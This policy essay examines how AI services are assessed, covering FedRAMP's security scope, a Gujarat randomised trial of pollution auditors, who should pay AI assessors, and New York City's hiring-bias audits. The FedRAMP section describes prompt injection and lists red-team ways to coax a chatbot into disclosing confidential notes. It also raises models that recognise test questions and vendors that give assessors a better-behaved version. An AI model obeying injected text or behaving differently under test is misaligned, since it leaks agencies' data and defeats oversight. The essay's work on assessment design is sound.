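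The requirements cover the ordinary cloud computing behind the AI product, including the servers that run it, who can administer them, how data is encrypted, what the logs record and how quickly the company fixes known flaws. The assessment firm Schellman says the scope includes whatever is likely to handle federal customer data or could affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and "nothing else has to be in your boundary".

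FedRAMP does not assess whether a model's answers are accurate. A chatbot that invents a legal citation has not exposed anyone's data or damaged any records. FedRAMP also sets no acceptable rate of false answers and does not list harmful requests that the model must refuse.

Some restrictions on the government version limit what a misbehaving model can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists only the chat mode for the web version, with a more autonomous "Work mode" to come. Web search uses pages that OpenAI has already stored instead of fetching live ones. But agencies can also use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from the command line, where it carries out tasks with code. They must run one exact version with a configuration file that OpenAI supplies. An assessor can check that the file directs requests to the government address, but FedRAMP has no test for agent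 behaviour such as deleting the wrong directory while following an ambiguous instruction.

It is harder to tell whether FedRAMP covers prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads them may obey as if they came from its user. If the model then sends an agency's data to a stranger, that is a breach of confidentiality. FedRAMP defines a vulnerability as any attribute of a system that could help someone defeat its security controls, and susceptibility to prompt injection seems to fit. So prompt injection is arguably within FedRAMP's scope already, but the rules don't specify how an assessor should test for it or how much resistance is enough.

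Two services in the same class can also differ in their exposure to hostile text. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that, according to Perplexity, federal users can run live web searches on its certified service. A live search can bring in a page that an attacker wrote a minute ago. Stored pages can contain hostile text too, but OpenAI has a chance to screen them first. An agency that compares only the class of the two certificates will miss this difference.

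Other companies' services create another gap. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to document how it uses outside resources that could affect federal data, why it needs them and how it limits the harm they could do. Since November the Marketplace has listed these resources on each product's page, separating those that FedRAMP has certified from those it hasn't. An agency can therefore see when a chatbot depends on an outside model service, but not how that model behaves.

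### Encrypted in transit, and silent when asked

An agency might reasonably want the same certificate to include two requirements that protect confidentiality, "data are encrypted in transit" and "the model does not disclose confidential data when asked". Each takes one line to write.

Encryption in transit is an existing control, number SC-08 in NIST's catalogue, and assessors check it every year for Rev5 services at Class C. The assessor starts with a list of every connection that carries federal data. For each one, it reads the configuration that makes the server refuse unencrypted traffic, and preferably watches the provider deploy it to confirm that the configuration is in use. Then it tries to connect without encryption and with an obsolete protocol, and both attempts should fail. It can also capture some traffic and confirm that the contents are unreadable.

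These pieces of evidence support each other. The server applies the setting before it looks at what a message contains, so the assessor doesn't need to try many different messages. The provider can repeat the test automatically, for example with one program that reads the configuration and another that attempts the forbidden connection, which would give it the two methods that 20x requires at Class C. The assessor could still be wrong, because the list may omit a connection, which is why FedRAMP wanted Microsoft's diagrams, or the encryption software may have a bug. But the assessor knows where such gaps would be and can look for them, and once it has, the finding holds until somebody changes the system.

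Suppose an agency uses a chatbot to answer job applicants' questions about their applications. The chatbot reads the reviewers' confidential notes so it can explain a rejection in general terms, but it must not reveal the notes themselves.

The assessor can verify part of this requirement in the same way as encryption. If ordinary software fetches only the logged-in applicant's file, users can't persuade the model to reveal another applicant's notes, because it never receives them. The assessor reads the permission check, logs in as a test applicant, asks for someone else's file and looks in the logs to see what the software passed to the model.

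The reviewers' notes about the applicant are difficult to keep private because the model needs them to do its job. The developer has probably written an instruction such as "never reveal the reviewers' notes". The assessor can verify that the instruction is there, but has to try to get round it to validate that it works. The assessor might add an invented remark to a test file, saying that a reviewer doubted one of the references, and then ask for the notes directly. It might ask again in Portuguese, or while claiming to be the head of recruitment, or ask the chatbot which of ten possible remarks is false.

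The service fails if the model reveals the planted remark even once, but a thousand refusals show only that those attempts didn't work on that version. The next applicant may try a different approach, and because such services usually choose words partly at random, even a question the model has refused before may get a different answer. Because refusing is a learned behaviour, the assessor can't check a setting instead of testing.

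A filter on the chatbot's replies would catch the planted remark if it were repeated word for word, but might miss a reply such as "you may want to choose your references more carefully". It is also unclear whether that reply should count as a disclosure, since it might be the kind of general explanation the agency wanted. Two competent assessors could mark it differently, so the agency would have to write down what counts as a disclosure, with examples, before anyone could test for it consistently.

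The only way to close the finding completely is to withhold the notes from the model, for example by having an employee write a short explanation for each applicant and giving the chatbot only that. The requirement then becomes an ordinary access control again, but the agency has to do the work it had hoped to save.

FedRAMP seems aware of the general problem. Its definitions bar providers from using the output of generative AI as "deterministic telemetry", meaning factual, reproducible data about the state of a system. The rule stops a company from asking a model whether the firewall is on and submitting the answer as evidence. A record of a chatbot's replies still has value, because the record is a fact about those replies. An assessor could report that several hundred attempts of stated kinds, on a stated version, produced no disclosure. This finding would fit among the limits that FedRAMP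 asks assessors to report when they matter to a customer. It would be useful to an agency, but weaker than the finding on encryption.

### Adding AI controls to the list

NIST has proposed "control overlays" for AI. An overlay adapts existing controls to a particular technology by selecting the relevant ones and adding guidance on how to apply them. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST planned overlays for five cases: generative AI assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. An overlay would bind cloud providers only if FedRAMP adopted it. None of the controls that FedRAMP's 2026 rules list for yearly assessment are written specifically for AI.

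Many of those controls would extend easily to a model. The rules already require integrity checks on software and information, and an assessor could confirm that the file of weights in use is the one the developer approved. An inventory of components could include each model and its version. The principle of least privilege, that an account should have only the permissions its work requires, applies to the account an AI agent uses. Logs could record what the agent did with its tools. A firm accredited for cloud assessments could check all of this with roughly the skills it has now. The checks would be worth doing because an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, even if someone persuades it to try.

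Input validation extends less well to AI models. If a form asks for a date, a programmer can define a valid entry and reject everything else. But a chatbot is supposed to accept any sentence, and hostile sentences look much like innocent ones. Red-team exercises, in which people attack a system as an adversary would, are already on the yearly list at Class C. An assessor can confirm that capable people attacked the model and can read what they found, but this raises the problem of the job applicants' chatbot again. Although an overlay can make the attacks more systematic, they still won't be equivalent to checking a configuration file.

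### When the model changes

An assessor's findings apply to the system it examined, and AI companies replace their models often. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by how much security risk they bring. Routine ones, such as ordinary patches, need no notice. The provider tells its agency customers about an "adaptive" change within ten business days after finishing it. A "transformative" change brings risks serious enough to need in-depth assessment. It requires notice at least 30 business days before work starts, a second notice with the final plans, and two more afterwards. A change of certification class needs a new assessment.

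FedRAMP gives adding models to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, provided that this doesn't expose federal data to new services. Its examples of transformative changes include adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, for instance because the provider will train on that data or send it to another company.

The provider classifies each change itself and keeps records that FedRAMP can ask to see. For transformative changes, the rules recommend but do not require that an assessor review the plans where human judgement is necessary. FedRAMP explained in its 2025 draft of the standard that an authorization should usually let a provider improve a service without asking permission first.

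This is sensible for conventional security. Installing new weights on the same servers doesn't change the encryption, accounts or logs, and a six-week wait for every new model would keep agencies on worse models. The provider is also expected to verify, after an adaptive change, that existing functions still work and the configuration is still secure.

The reasoning fails when the model is the safeguard. If the job applicants' chatbot keeps the reviewers' notes private only because the model follows an instruction, the old model's test results don't show that a new model will do the same. Yet replacing the model could count as an adaptive change, because the data goes to the same places as before. Agencies might hear about it two weeks later, and an assessor might not look at the service again until the annual assessment, which concentrates on the security indicators.

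OpenAI adds new model versions to its government service as it releases them and doesn't offer legacy models there. An agency's developers can choose a dated version while it is available, test it on their own tasks, and test its successor before switching. But the agency has to do that testing itself, and it can't stay indefinitely on the version it tested.

A certificate for behaviour would need a stricter rule. The provider would have to name the model version on the certificate, give notice before replacing it, and rerun an agreed set of tests on the replacement. This rule seems reasonable for a chatbot that reads confidential notes while talking to the public, but it would probably cost more than it was worth for one that drafts emails.

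### Whether the narrow scope is a fault

In a 2024 draft framework for prioritizing emerging technologies, FedRAMP described its aim as giving agencies the tools to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their data. It never promised to certify a model's behaviour. It adopted the word "certification" partly so that nobody would confuse its approval with an agency's own authorization to operate. In its announcement, OpenAI likewise stated that use of its service was subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions.

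Leaving that decision with agencies makes sense because an error rate that is harmless in one use could be disastrous in another. One office might use a model to suggest newsletter titles, while another uses the same model to summarise disability claims. The office that will use the model knows which errors matter and has real examples to test it on. FedRAMP would have to guess at both, or set one threshold for every use. A security programme that also tried to certify accuracy would probably do it badly, and might take attention away from the encryption and patching that it can check.

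This is a convincing defence of leaving accuracy and most harmful output out of FedRAMP's checks. It depends on agencies having people who can test models. Many may not, since agencies often lack the staff even for a thorough security review. An agency in a hurry may also take "FedRAMP certified" to mean more than it does, though that is hardly FedRAMP's fault if the documents are clear.

The defence is weaker for disclosure. A chatbot that discloses confidential notes to anyone who words the request cleverly has failed to protect confidentiality, which is one of the things FedRAMP was set up to protect. An agency is no more able than an assessor to find every wording that would work.

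## A randomised trial of who chooses and pays the auditor

A single case such as GCC High can't show how much being paid by the client distorts assessors' reports, because nobody knows what the same firms would have written if someone else had hired them. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to measuring this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They compared factories that hired their own auditors with factories whose auditors were chosen and paid by someone else.

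### Auditors who worked for the plants

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants with high pollution potential. In the part of the scheme that the researchers studied, each plant hired a private audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the board.

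The scheme had safeguards much like those FedRAMP applies to its 3PAOs. Audit teams had to hold relevant degrees, and the board recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and void that auditor's reports for other plants. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

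Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The board barely reviewed them because it thought they were useless for enforcement. Because the board did not follow up on the reports, industry went to court to have the requirement thrown out, but lost. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

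### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
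3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

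The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the recheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the rechecks, a measure of how much they vary. This put different pollutants on one scale, so the researchers could average the scores.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers both an auditor's reading and an independent one for plants in both groups.

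### What the rechecks found

The clearest signs that auditors made up readings came from suspended particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas. Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the recheckers found, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit cost less than measuring a clean chimney.

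| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% of readings | 5% of readings |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that rechecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between reported and rechecked pollution | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 standard deviations too low |

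The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and narrowed the gap between reported and rechecked pollution by nearly 70%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the recheckers did.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. Better auditors moving to the new system therefore can't explain the result. This matters for a scheme that relies on accreditation, because an accreditor would have found the same qualifications at the firm whichever rules applied.

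About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves. Pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a 28% reduction according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own research network. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The rise was small because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above the limits.

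Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. The emissions result is less secure than the reporting result. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contribute a lot to it, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the plants had reason to fear a penalty, and FedRAMP could hardly threaten one by the end of the GCC High review.

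### Why the trial can't isolate payment

The trial tested the four changes as a package. A sample of 473 plants was too small to give useful estimates of each change's separate effect.

The changes also depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the auditor still has a reason to be lenient. Rechecks are a weak deterrent as long as a reputation for leniency brings in clients. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling. And if nobody checks the auditor, it can keep a higher fee without doing more work, or take a bribe on top of it.

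The study has some evidence on the separate parts, but it doesn't come from the randomisation. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been rechecked at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at such plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

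So the trial doesn't show that changing who pays would have been enough, and under Gujarat's later reform plants pay for their audits again. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one, notes that the state's revised audit scheme of January 2015 cited the study. According to J-PAL, since March 2015 software has assigned auditors at random across the state, with no choice left to auditors or officials, and plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. A plant can therefore no longer pick a lenient auditor or bargain over the fee. A programme like FedRAMP could copy this without finding a new source of money, but the trial tested the full package of changes, so its results might not hold for this version.

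FedRAMP should also expect a smaller improvement than Gujarat saw. The old Gujarat system had almost no working oversight, while FedRAMP's office reads assessors' reports, sometimes very closely, and A2LA reviews the firms every year. Reading a report is still a weaker check than sending a second team to repeat some of the tests. FedRAMP's documented complaints are about incomplete and inaccurate testing, and changing who pays assessors would not by itself correct gaps in their technical knowledge, such as how multi-factor authentication works.

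### A second instrument for a model

The rechecks worked because two teams with the same equipment can separately measure the soot a chimney gives off. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are nearly always lower than the recheck is probably not measuring honestly.

The closest equivalent for a model's behaviour is a second assessor who reruns a random sample of the first one's tests. The second assessor would need the same requests, settings, tools and scoring rules, and would compare failure rates instead of individual answers, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the first assessor reports that a model complied with 20 of 2,000 harmful requests and a rerun of 2,000 finds 60, something is wrong, but three in a rerun of 100 could still be chance, even though the rate is the same. Rechecking a model would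 therefore often take a larger sample than rechecking the chimney did, and for very rare failures both assessors would probably find none.

The second assessor would also need to know that the model hadn't changed in the meantime. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, mentions an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks whether the "fingerprint" of a model behind an interface has changed. The first assessor would have to report how it tested the model. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of how evaluators report their work, found that most reports left out what type of access the evaluators had and their conflicts of interest.

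A rerun would catch invented or selectively reported results, but it would repeat any weaknesses in the original tests. If the first assessor tried harmful requests only in English, the rerun would also be only in English. A second assessor could write new tests of the same claim, but a different result might mean only that the two had tested different things. The Gujarat teams avoided this problem because they followed standardised procedures.

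This makes the accuracy bonus hard to copy. If assessors earned more for agreeing with each other, their safest choice would be to run the obvious tests their colleagues would also run, and an assessor who found an unusual fault might lose money. A bonus makes more sense where the right answer is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the employer secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, this would mean training a fault into a model before giving it to the assessor.

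Unannounced checks should transfer more easily. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters or turn down the boiler that day, but they didn't know when a recheck would happen. A second assessor could test an AI service through ordinary customer accounts, which would reveal whether the developer had given the first assessor a better-behaved version. This wouldn't help if the model recognised the test questions, and a customer account doesn't give white-box access.

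### Who else could pay an AI assessor

Philanthropy and AI developers currently fund most organisations that assess frontier models. Appendix G of *Frontier AI Auditing* lists alternative funders, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, an industry-wide levy, and mixtures of these. It favours giving particular attention to insurers and regulators but recommends no funding model because there is so little evidence. It cites the Gujarat trial as a rare piece of such evidence.

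The appendix concentrates on where the money would come from and says less about who would assign the assessor. A more complete design is in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo from an American policy organisation. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. For the other options, the likely assigner is whoever controls the money, and each would bring a new pressure of its own:

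| Who pays | Who would probably assign the assessor | New pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The insurer | Keeping the developer as a customer, and neglecting losses too large for the insurer to pay |
| Regulator's pool | The regulator | Political influence, delay, and reluctance to expose the regulator's own mistakes |
| Business customers | The customers, or a body acting for them | Waiting for someone else to pay, and wanting a pass for a product they already depend on |
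| Industry levy | An industry body or an independent one | Influence by the largest contributors over budgets and rules |
| Opt-in fees | The federal clearinghouse | Keeping developers from leaving, and political influence |

A mixed scheme could weaken the pressure from one payer by adding another. For example, insurers and a public pool might share the cost so that neither controlled the whole budget, but somebody would still have to choose the assessor.

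The clearinghouse is the closest of these to the Gujarat package, since the developer would neither choose the auditor nor pay it directly. Its weakness is that membership is voluntary, so a developer that expected a harsh auditor could stay out, whereas a Gujarat plant that refused its audit risked being shut down. The government would have to make membership worth having, perhaps by requiring it of companies that sell to federal agencies. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and a federal clearinghouse might be exposed to it too. Assigning auditors by lottery from a qualified list would help, because an official who assigns them case by case can come under pressure.

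The most detailed argument for insurers is Weil's (2026) *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment, whether it does the work itself or hires a specialist. This is an advantage over a flat fee from a pool, which gives an assessor no stake in being right. But *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. An insurer would need a good assessment before it could provide the incentive for one. Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect catastrophes large enough to bankrupt the insurer, and wants public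 oversight for those. This is a large gap, because such catastrophes are the main reason many people want frontier models audited.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run an industry fund, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool their money. Industry would help academics and non-profits define who qualifies as an assessor. That seems reasonable, since developers know a lot about testing models, but it would give them some influence over which assessors qualify, even if they couldn't choose among them.

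Under all of these payment schemes, an auditor can still hope for other work from the company it audits. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) warns that an auditor appointed by a public body can still have a conflict of interest if it sells the same company other services. FedRAMP lets a firm advise a company on one product while assessing another. An AI scheme that assigned assessors at random but kept this rule would still give them a good reason to please the developer.

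### The case for letting the client pay

Under client payment, a developer with a model to release can quickly hire an assessor instead of waiting for an official to appoint one. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* accepts that public appointment adds bureaucracy, may cause delays and could limit the supply of audits. The Gujarat trial showed little sign of these problems. Plants under the new rules submitted audits about as often as the others (70% in both years, against 74% in the first and 64% in the second), and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. However, the trial drew on existing auditors, who all did much the same job.

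Far fewer people can assess frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred full-time, dedicated safety evaluators, in a handful of organisations that tend to specialise. A lottery would sometimes assign an expert on biological weapons to test for deception, and restricting it to the right specialists might leave only two or three candidates. This shortage is the best practical argument against random assignment for now. It is a weaker argument for having clients pay their assessors, because a levy can also fund training and hiring.

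Defenders of client payment also expect competition and reputation to keep assessors honest. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private verifiers, favours a competitive marketplace. In Gujarat's competitive market, prices fell below the cost of doing the work. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence elsewhere that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, and they think reputation works better in markets with few firms. AI assessment is such a market now. But the firms that worked under both sets of rules had the same reputation at stake at every plant, and they still reported differently for clients who had hired them.

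The most familiar precedent is financial audit, where companies generally choose and pay their own auditors. The United States kept that arrangement after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but in 2002 it created a separate board, the PCAOB, to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine those who do it badly. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to organise AI audits, uses that experience to recommend an oversight board for AI auditors. It also describes significant benefits of having a regulator choose the auditor or a central fund pay it. The precedent therefore supports client payment only if someone also checks the auditors' work.

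An assessor would need time to learn how a frontier developer trains and tests its models, just as a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, which is a good reason not to draw a new assessor every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer audit assignments where starting afresh is expensive. A three-year assignment at a fixed fee, with a different firm rechecking part of the work, would give the assessor that time even if the developer paid.

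## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias every year. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who needs to examine only the software's outputs. These audits are therefore a working example of compulsory, output-based assessment by private firms.

### Which tools need an audit

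The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs in the city or to screen staff for promotion. The term covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

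Two companies can rent the same software for scoring CVs and have different duties. A company needs an audit if it treats the score as the main criterion, but not if it says an interview counts for just as much. Each employer makes this judgement for itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

### What the auditor calculates

The auditor starts with the selection rate, the share of applicants in a group whom the tool moves forward. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor then compares each group with the most selected one:

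**impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group**

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 200 women (15%) and 50 of 250 men (20%). The impact ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75, and the ratio for men is 1.

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or set any other pass mark. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of even 0.2 without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

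For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. Employers don't have to send their audits to the city, which keeps no public register of them.

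### Who counts as independent

*10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) explains that the city's rules bar anyone involved in using, developing or distributing a hiring tool from auditing it. The rules also bar employees of the company that wants to use the tool. An auditor may not have a financial stake in the employer or the product, but may take a fee from the employer, the arrangement that went badly in Gujarat.

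No body accredits the auditors. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other people working under the law in the second half of 2023. The interviewees based their claims to competence on backgrounds as varied as social statistics, software engineering and occupational psychology. Some employers had given early audits to another of their own departments, which they considered independent enough, but FedRAMP would not recognise such in-house assessors.

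### What the ratio cannot show

The impact ratio does not measure validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 if enough people applied, but it would be useless for identifying the better workers among them.

The required categories also leave out disability and age, so software that automatically rejects older applicants could still get perfect ratios in a Local Law 144 audit. The federal employment regulator's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that did this (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024).

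A good ratio in one workplace may not hold in another. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's own worked example appears to merge different jobs as well. Pooling can hide large differences, as in this invented case:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
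| Warehouse jobs | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 (women) |
| Call-centre jobs | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 (men) |
| Both together | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 1.0 |

The measure for scoring tools has a similar weakness. If 100 women and 100 men apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and they are all men. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144*, before the law took effect, that the median measure could not reliably detect bias. They worked at Holistic AI, which became one of the two most frequent auditors under the law.

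Another problem is that the auditor has to leave out applicants who don't state their sex or race. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83% reported missing information about sex or race. They calculated how much the missing information could change each ratio. In the example with the ratio of 0.75, suppose that another 40 applicants, all women, had not stated their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 30 out of 240, and the ratio would fall to 0.63. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.46.

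On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%, which is still high for audits that some companies presented as proof of fairness.

### Few audits, and little enforcement

Early compliance appeared very low. In autumn 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

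These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, where outsiders can't tell whether an employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

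Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $550,000 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

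By November 2024 the published results looked less favorable. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because each audit contains many ratios. The researchers also found 2024 renewals for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

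The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' audits. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review did not cover employers that had published none.

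DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of audits and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Without such a process, DCWP is unlikely to catch an employer that hides its audit, because applicants seldom know the audit exists.

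Since that reply, the department has gained a larger budget and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine has also set up a research and analytics division and taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, but an employer can still decide that its tool is out of scope.

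### What the auditors experienced

Groves and colleagues describe the audit as technically straightforward. The auditors' main difficulty was getting the data. Employers usually rent their hiring tools, and the vendor often holds the records, but the law places no duty on vendors. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance and that the firm had to be fairly aggressive to get what it needed.

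Auditors also had to decide which data to use, with little guidance from the city. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A client could do the same before sharing its data with the auditor.

Some clients had no demographic data and argued that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. One had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. Auditors sometimes guessed people's sex and race from their names, although the rules forbid this. A reader can't tell from an impact ratio whether it was calculated from such guesses or from real records.

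Disputes about which software the law covered arose before an audit began. Several auditors said the law's definition was too open to interpretation, and one described clients who first asked whether an audit was a good use of resources. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law blamed the narrow definition on lobbying by vendors and large employers.

The auditors disagreed about what independence required. Some sold advice alongside audits and saw no conflict, and one said that working closely with clients had improved the data enough to allow a better audit. Others thought that an auditor should only assess, and two of them avoided calling themselves auditors because they gave advice, which they found more lucrative. FedRAMP has a written rule on this, but New York largely left the decision to the auditing firms, which have a financial interest in it.

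### Whether the audit measures too little

The impact ratio's main strength is that anyone with the counts can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer, without knowing how the model works. The arithmetic is simple enough for software to do, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their auditing firm built to automate compliance. The calculation should take little effort, though getting the data may take more.

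Most of the audits used records of real applicants, so the auditor didn't have to invent test cases that might not resemble real use. An assessor trying to make a chatbot reveal confidential notes must write such cases. Complete records of a tool's outputs are good evidence on the narrow question of how often it selected each group during a stated period.

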